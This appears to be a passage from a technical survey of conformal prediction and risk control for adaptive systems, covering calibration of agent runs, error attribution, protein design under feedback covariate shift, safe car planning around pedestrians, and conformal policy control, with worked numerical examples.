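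Estimating the success of the whole run directly is also difficult, because an average over steps can hide opposite errors. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer 300 questions by searching Wikipedia passages, and at each step asked it for the probability that its final answer would be correct. On average, the stated probability was 17 percentage points below the actual success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. A single correction fitted to all steps reduced the overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but among the steps with enough data, the worst still had an error of 26 points.

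### Calibrating everything an agent did

Software agents search for documents, call tools and then answer, and a good-looking answer can rest on a bad search. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, treat the entire run as one case, from the user's request through every search and tool result to the final answer. Each step gets a risk score Sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the run's score is

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) · … · (1 − S_T).

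Step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 give S = 0.316. The formula multiplies as if the steps were independent, but the guarantee here doesn't require independent steps, because S only ranks the runs and calibration sets the cut-off from their actual outcomes.

The system accepts a run if S is at most a threshold, and otherwise abstains, tries again or calls a person. The loss is 1 if the system accepts a run in which any step failed. Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below α if complete runs are exchangeable. Suppose that 5% of all runs are accepted with a wrong final answer, and another 10% are accepted with an answer that looks right but rests on an irrelevant document. Calibration on final answers controls only the 5%. Opoku and Banahene's method controls the combined 15%, because its loss counts both kinds of failure.

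They tested the method on an agent that retrieved Wikipedia passages and used a simple counting tool, without a commercial language model. Halfway through, they made the tasks harder. The target loss was 8%, but the loss on the harder tasks was 35.5% when they calibrated on final answers and 22.9% when they used a fixed threshold on whole runs. Calibrating on whole runs was therefore not enough to handle the shift. Giving more weight to calibration runs that resembled the current ones, with an allowance for the smaller effective sample size, reduced the loss to 5.5%.

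That last version accepted only 13.6% of the harder tasks. Since the loss counts accepted failures as a share of all runs, a loss of 5.5% means about 40% of the accepted runs contained a failure. If the system responds to a risky run by searching again, the loss for that run is zero, and the guarantee does not cover the new attempt.

Another theorem covers shifted data, but it adds a term for how far the current runs are from the weighted calibration runs. In one test, Opoku and Banahene estimated the total allowance for drift and sampling error at 67.5 percentage points, far too much for a useful guarantee with an 8% target. The measured loss was only 0.3%, but the system intervened in 97.7% of cases.

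The calibration runs also need to include whatever the agent will read from other agents. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated thresholds to 90% coverage on models answering alone. Coverage fell to 74% when the models had first read unanimous wrong answers attributed to others.

### Finding the decisive error

In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) try to locate the decisive error in a group of agents' failed run, meaning the earliest error from which the agents could not recover. Each exchangeable case is a failed run with its decisive error labelled. The prediction set is an unbroken stretch of steps, which is easier for a developer to inspect than steps scattered over a long record.

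A language model first scores each step for how likely it is to be the decisive error. For each step, one version of the method then adds up the scores through that step and divides by the number of steps in the run. If a five-step run has scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the results are 0.02, 0.14, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30. In a calibration run where step 2 was the decisive error, the run's nonconformity score would be 0.14. In a new run with a threshold of 0.2, the prediction set would contain the first three steps.

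The running total never falls, so the set contains the decisive error exactly when the total at the step with that error is at or below the threshold, and the rank proof applies. A second version sums from the end and keeps the last part of the run. A third keeps only the steps that the other two both keep, which suits errors in the middle.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 184 real failed runs with errors labelled by people. At 80% coverage, keeping the first part of a run ruled out 31% of the steps on average, compared with 12% for keeping the last part, because most decisive errors came early. On artificial runs with mostly early errors, keeping the first part ruled out 63% to 65% of the steps for one group of agents with each of the three scoring models. One of these models was hardly better than guessing at finding the error, so most of the gain must have come from knowing where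 errors usually occur.

A developer can also return the agents to the first step in the set and let them try again with a record of the failed attempt. The guarantee covers whether they go back far enough, but not whether the new attempt succeeds. On three sets of arithmetic problems, restarting from the first step in the calibrated set succeeded in 68% to 77% of cases. Restarting from the single most suspicious step succeeded in 67% to 76%, a difference well within the experiment's uncertainty.

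## 2022–2026: systems whose own choices produce the data

A protein engineer wants a protein that glows more brightly than any she has measured. She trains a model on a few hundred measurements and uses it to propose a new protein. Different measurements would have led to a different model and a different proposal, so the new protein depends on the ones she has already measured. KnowNo avoids this dependence by keeping the robot's planner fixed between calibration and use. The engineer can't keep her model fixed, because she collects data to change what it proposes next.

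Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, call this situation feedback covariate shift. The training cases are independent draws from one distribution, and together they determine the distribution of the next input. The relation between a protein's sequence and its brightness stays the same.

### Weights for a model that would have been different

Ordinary weighted conformal prediction requires a new distribution that does not depend on the calibration data. Suppose the engineer has only two proteins, A and B, and tosses a fair coin to decide which to measure first. If it is A, which glows brightly, she picks A again with probability 90%. If it is B, which is dim, she picks either one next with equal probability. We know that she measured one of each, but not the order. A then B has probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and B then A has probability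 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that she measured A second is therefore 0.25/0.30, or 83%.

Ordinary weights use only the distribution she ended up with. They give a 90% probability that A is the newer case if she measured A first, and 50% if she measured B first. Both figures are wrong because the weights leave out the different choices she would have made if she had measured in the other order.

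Fannjiang and colleagues therefore calculate each case's weight as if that case were the new one and all the others, including the actual new case, were the training data:

wᵢ ∝ p(xᵢ | model trained on all the other cases) / p(xᵢ in the original data).

In the example, A's weight is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and B's is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so A has 1/1.2 of the total, or 83%.

The new protein's brightness is unknown, so the method tries every candidate value, as full conformal prediction does. Each candidate value changes the weights as well as the scores, because the imagined training sets include the new protein with that brightness. With 384 measured proteins and 111 candidate values, this would mean training 42,735 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, the predictions are linear in the candidate value, so 385 model fits are enough.

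An engineer with plenty of data can avoid these calculations by training the model on one part of the data and calibrating on another. The calibration cases then don't influence the model or its proposals, so the ordinary likelihood ratio is valid again. This works for only one round, because the dependence returns if she adds the designed proteins to her data and repeats the process.

### Designing fluorescent proteins

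Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on variants of two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured all 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations, so a measured brightness was available for any protein the model proposed. In each trial, the team trained a ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random variants and then drew one new variant with probability proportional to

exp(λ × predicted brightness).

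With λ = 0 every variant is equally likely, and larger values favour variants with bright predictions.

With a 90% target and 2,000 trials per setting, coverage for blue fluorescence was close to the target and never above 92.4%. Larger values of λ produced brighter proteins but longer intervals. At λ = 6, with 96 or 192 training variants, many intervals included the entire range of measured brightness. Ordinary covariate-shift weights often gave longer intervals than the new weights, but no theorem guarantees that the ordinary weights are always conservative.

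In a second experiment, Fannjiang and colleagues designed proteins for the shell of a virus that can carry gene therapies into cells. They had more than eight million labelled sequences, so they used separate training and calibration data. Coverage was very close to 90% for every λ from 1 to 7, but at λ = 7 more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite. They suggest inspecting such results to choose λ, and here they considered 4 or 5 a reasonable compromise. However, the guarantee applies to a λ fixed in advance, and choosing λ after seeing the intervals makes it depend on the data.

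### Weighing every possible order

Laboratories usually repeat the cycle of measuring, training and proposing. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* extends the reasoning to any number of rounds, and in principle to any joint distribution with a density f. If we know all n + 1 values but not their order, the probability that case i is the newest is

pᵢ = (sum of f over all orders that end with case i) / (sum of f over all orders).

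The method uses these permutation weights in the weighted quantile and gives the new case an infinite score. For exchangeable data, n! of the (n + 1)! equally likely orders end with case i, so each weight is 1/(n + 1), as in ordinary conformal prediction. The calculation for proteins A and B uses the same formula with only two orders.

A guarantee that holds for any distribution can still be useless. In the earlier example of yearly measurements that always exceed all previous ones, only the increasing order is possible. The newest value therefore has all the weight, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set excludes nothing.

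Anyone who knew the full distribution f could calculate the probability of each answer directly, but the formula requires only part of f because the rest cancels. The probability of a sequence of measurements is the product of the probabilities of choosing each input, given the data so far, and the probabilities of each answer, given its input. If the relation between input and answer never changes, the answer probabilities have the same product in every order, so they cancel. Only the probabilities of the system's own choices remain, and its designer can compute them.

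The number of orders is a harder problem. Ten calibration cases and a new one can be ordered in 11! (about 40 million) ways, and 20 and a new one in about 5 × 10¹⁹. If the first n cases are random draws and training ignores the order of the data, the number of terms for round t falls to (n + 1)(n + 2) … (n + t). With 32 initial cases, the fifth round still has about 52 million terms. The proposed approximation considers only which cases could have filled the last d positions. With d = 2, the fifth round needs 36 × 37 = 1,332 terms.

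These approximate weights no longer have an exact guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental. On the fluorescent proteins, with 32 initial cases and d = 2, coverage stayed above the target in all five rounds. It fell below the target in some rounds with unweighted conformal prediction or the one-round weights of Fannjiang and colleagues. With a small neural network, d = 3 was enough to maintain coverage for ten rounds, and d = 4 added little. In tests of active learning, where a model repeatedly requests labels for the cases it is most uncertain about, the approximate weights maintained coverage for 70 rounds, while adaptive conformal inference fell short of the target.

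Some of the neural network's intervals were infinite, as in the virus experiment. The researchers could keep the intervals finite without losing coverage by limiting how strongly the system's choices shifted the data.

### A car and a pedestrian

Unlike a protein's brightness, which doesn't depend on why someone chose to measure it, a pedestrian's path changes in response to an approaching car. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, study a car that plans its route around a predicted path for the pedestrian. Each trajectory gives one nonconformity score, the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions at any moment. Calibration turns these scores into a safety margin, and the car plans a route that stays outside it.

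If the pedestrian often deviates by less than the current margin, the car can reduce the margin and take a faster route. But the margin came from trajectories recorded when the car drove more slowly, and the pedestrian may respond differently when it drives faster. Recalibrating at the faster speed gives another margin and another route. The car's designers can't use likelihood ratios to correct for the change in the pedestrian's behavior because they don't know how probable each pedestrian path is under the new plan.

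Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead assume a limit on how strongly the pedestrian reacts:

largest shift in the pedestrian's path ≤ b × largest change in the car's controls.

The car starts with a margin wide enough to be safe under its first plan. It drives that plan many times, and these runs are used to calibrate a new radius q. The next margin is safe if it is at least q plus the largest shift the change of plan could cause.

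Suppose the first margin is 2 metres, q is 1.2 metres, and b is 0.5 metres for each metre per second squared of acceleration. If the plan for a 1.5-metre margin changes the acceleration by at most 0.6 metres per second squared, the pedestrian's path shifts by at most 0.3 metres. Adding this shift to q gives 1.5 metres, so the update is safe. Going straight to 1.2 metres would leave no allowance for the pedestrian's reaction. The car can reduce the margin in steps by repeating the procedure.

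Each step needs new data from the current plan. For 90% confidence that a 90% radius is large enough, the method uses the 196th smallest of 200 scores. With fewer than 116 runs, it cannot set a finite radius. The guarantee also depends on b. If b is too low, the margin may be unsafe, and if it is very high, the car can hardly change its plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive conditions under which the margins and plans converge, and they tested the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

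*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper, gives an example in which calibrating on safe runs produces an unsafe controller. A vehicle's position x must not fall below 0. The controller's model assumes that the vehicle's velocity equals the control input u, but the true velocity is −(1 + x)u, so the vehicle moves in the opposite direction to the one the model predicts. During calibration, a constant negative input moves the vehicle away from 0, so every run is safe.

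Calibration sets r so that the largest model error is at most r in a share 1 − α of the runs. The new controller allows for model errors of up to r, so at x = 0 it applies an input of at least r, which should push the vehicle away from the edge. But the true velocity is then −r or lower, and the vehicle crosses the edge. The model error is twice the input, or at least 2r. A larger r would only make the controller push harder in the wrong direction. The proposed fix is again to limit each update, this time by capping how much the model error may increase.

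### Capping the change in policy

In conformal policy control, Prinster and colleagues also restrict what the system does, but they use likelihood ratios and calibrate the restriction itself. The user starts with a safe policy π₀, whose average loss is at most the tolerance α. Training has also produced an optimised policy π, which should give better results but may be unsafe. The method combines the two by capping the likelihood ratio at a number β:

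π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β · π₀(a | x)),

where x is the prompt or situation and a is the output. After capping, the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose there are three possible outputs, and the third is infeasible, like a protein that cannot be made. The table shows how often each policy would choose each output.

| Policy | First output | Second output | Third output (infeasible) |
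|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cap of 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Cap of 2 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Optimised policy | 10% | 30% | 60% |

With a cap of 1, the probabilities before rescaling are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A very low cap reproduces the safe policy, and a high enough cap reproduces the optimised one. If the user tolerates 20% infeasible outputs, the best cap in this example is 1.

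The user doesn't know in advance which outputs are infeasible, so the method estimates the risk from labelled outputs of the safe policy. It weights each one by wᵢ = π_β(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) and accepts a cap only if

(w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ + w_max) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + w_max) ≤ α.

The losses Lᵢ lie between 0 and 1. The extra w_max represents the next output, which is assumed to have the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. Suppose the calibration set has 100 outputs in exactly the safe policy's proportions. At a cap of 1, the weights add up to 100, of which the infeasible outputs account for 20, and w_max is 2. The estimate is 22/102, or 21.6%, which is too high. The largest acceptable cap is about 0.71, which gives a true risk of 18.5%.

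### Searching from cautious to bold

Prinster and colleagues choose a policy with the same search they used for the medical answers, raising the cap from its lowest value and stopping before the first value that fails the test. Estimating the risk of every candidate and taking the highest cap that looks safe would favour candidates whose estimates are too low by chance. The order of the search matters because the risk may not rise steadily with the cap. If outputs with moderately high likelihood ratios are dangerous and those with the highest ratios are harmless, a policy with a higher cap can pass the test after one with a lower cap has failed.

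The program can generate an output with the chosen cap by rejection sampling, which means drawing a draft from the optimised policy and accepting it with probability min(1, βπ₀/π). With a cap of 1, it accepts every draft of the first two outputs in the table and one in six of the third. Half of all drafts pass, so each final output takes two drafts on average. This method produces the capped probabilities without calculating the rescaling factor, which would require a sum over every possible output. For low caps, it is more efficient to draw drafts from the safe policy. A user who changes the tolerance has to choose a new cap but does not need to retrain the model.

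### The guarantee and its conditions

With exact weights, the expected loss of the next output satisfies

E[L] ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · ε,

where ε limits the average relative change in the cap when one calibration case replaces another. If α = 0.1 and a replacement changes the cap by 2% on average, the limit on the expected loss is 11.8%.

The extra term is needed because the selected cap depends on the calibration cases, and the loss may not fall as the cap falls. Raising the cap by 2% changes the probability of any output by at most about 2%, so the expected loss cannot change abruptly. This holds for any loss function, which was not true when the threshold controlled which claims were deleted.

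The theorem also requires the following:

- The safe policy's true risk is at most α, and the cap search can start from a setting that passes the test.
- The environment is stationary, so the mix of prompts and the consequences of an output do not change.
- The developer can compute the probability that each policy gives to an output, and every output that is possible under one policy is possible under the others.
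- The weights are exact.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. After the first round, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which depends on earlier results, so the exact weights are the permutation weights described above. Prinster and colleagues approximate these weights by treating all past policies as one mixture, and they estimate w_max from a sample of outputs. The theorem does not cover either approximation. Its guarantee, like marginal coverage, holds only on average over prompts and calibration sets.

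### Sequences of 32 tokens

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Each candidate is a sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32, and some are infeasible. The aim is to find feasible sequences that contain four hidden patterns. The safe policy was a language model with 14 million parameters, trained on improvements that an evolutionary search had found. In each later round, the researchers sampled sequences, scored them, and trained the model to prefer the better ones.

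Without control, more than 80% of the model's outputs soon became infeasible. With conformal policy control, the infeasible share followed the chosen tolerance while the sequences' scores kept improving. At tolerances above 60%, the controlled model found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. Those tolerances are loose, so this result is not evidence that strict limits would leave sequence quality unharmed.

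In another test, a two-dimensional search problem with a 40% limit on violations, conformal policy control stayed well below that limit. A standard method exceeded it at all three settings tried.

Each action in the sequence experiment is a whole sequence. The guarantee applies to the share of infeasible sequences, and the loss doesn't score tokens separately. The method therefore doesn't need a correct next token, which free generation lacks. A developer could apply the same approach to a chatbot by treating a prompt and its complete answer as one case and using a grader's verdict as the loss.

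Longer outputs make this difficult. The cap limits each weight, but small differences at each token still multiply over a whole text. Suppose a text involves 100 independent choices between two tokens, with probabilities of 90% and 10% under the safe policy and 60% and 40% under the optimised one. With a cap of 1, the program would accept at most about 0.12% of drafts, so it would need more than 800 drafts on average for each final text. The weights would also vary too much for 1,000 calibration texts to justify such a cap, so the method would have to stay closer to the safe policy.

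### Protection against an unlucky calibration set

In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (November 2026), Guo, Prinster and colleagues proposed a method intended to keep the selected policy's risk below α with probability 1 − δ, not just on average. The candidate policies come from a finite list, such as a set of different sampling temperatures.

The method first approximates the permutation weights with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which is much faster than going through every order. It makes a table with a row for each policy and a column for each past case, and enters the probability that the policy gives to the action in that case. Then it rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to one. The last row gives the weights for the candidate policy.

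The result is approximate. Suppose the old policy chooses each of two actions with probability 50%, and the candidate chooses the second with probability 80%. If the data contain one case of each action, the case with the second action is the newer one with probability 80%, but the Sinkhorn algorithm gives 67%. Guo and colleagues found that the error was small in their own tests. Their table also holds the policies fixed, whereas the exact weights account for how the policies would have differed if the data had come in another order.

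Next, the method adds a safety allowance to each candidate's estimated risk. To set the allowance, it multiplies each case's contribution to the estimation error by a random number from a normal distribution, adds up the results for each candidate, and records the largest sum. It repeats this many times and uses the 1 − δ quantile of the recorded sums as the allowance. A candidate qualifies if its estimated risk plus the allowance is at most α. If none qualifies, the system uses the safe policy.

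The allowance applies to all candidates at once, so the user can pick any that qualifies. However, the finite-sample guarantee is lost, and the chosen confidence is guaranteed only as the number of rounds grows without limit. The theorem also requires every policy to give each action at least a minimum probability, and the data-collection process to stabilize.

In tests on breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection, where each round's results influenced the next policy, the method usually kept the risk below the target and had lower risk than the alternatives. A third test used questions about safety and allowed the model to refuse to answer. The researchers fixed the sequence of models for this test in advance, so the policy changed but there was no feedback loop. In a fourth test, on medical claims, the policy did not change.

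### Testing a fixed list on dependent data

*StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, November 2026) avoids the question of which orders were possible. The method fixes a finite list of policies and a trained forecasting model before testing starts. For example, each policy might set a different width for the interval around a forecast of electricity demand. Once each day's demand is known, the method records the loss that every policy would have had that day.

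The days need not be exchangeable, and the risk may change over time. Xu and Lu therefore define a policy's risk as an average over the days tested. For each day, they take the expected loss given everything known before the outcome, and then average these expectations. The actual loss may be above or below its expectation, but the difference averages zero given the past. Statisticians call such a sequence of differences a martingale difference sequence, and bounds similar to those for independent cases apply to it. For losses between 0 and 1, a valid p-value is

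exp(−2N(α − average loss)²),

if the average loss is below α, and 1 otherwise, where N is the number of days. With 20 policies, a 10% risk limit, 90% confidence and 1,000 days, the simplest correction for multiple tests accepts policies with an average loss of at most 4.9%. With 10,000 days, the limit rises to 8.4%.

This test works for any finite N. Xu and Lu describe a less cautious version that estimates how much the losses vary, but its guarantee holds only for large N. They tried both on 49 combinations of dataset and type of error, with a 10% limit on the chance of certifying an unsafe policy. With the less cautious version, the riskiest certified policy was on average 0.9 percentage points below the risk limit, and at least one unsafe policy passed in 9.0% of runs. With the finite-sample version, the gap averaged 1.2 points and unsafe policies almost never passed.

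The gap was about 3 points for Learn then Test with methods for independent data. Xu and Lu attribute most of the improvement to their definition of risk, but that definition does not appear in the formula for the p-value. One of the older tests they used is at least as lenient as theirs on the same losses, so the gap must come from some other difference between the runs.

A certificate from StreamLTT applies to the period that supplied the data. If demand behaves differently next year, a certified policy may exceed its limit. The method also requires scoring all the policies against the same outcomes. This is possible for electricity demand, which is the same whichever interval a forecaster reports. But when a car takes one route, no one can observe how the pedestrian would have reacted to another.
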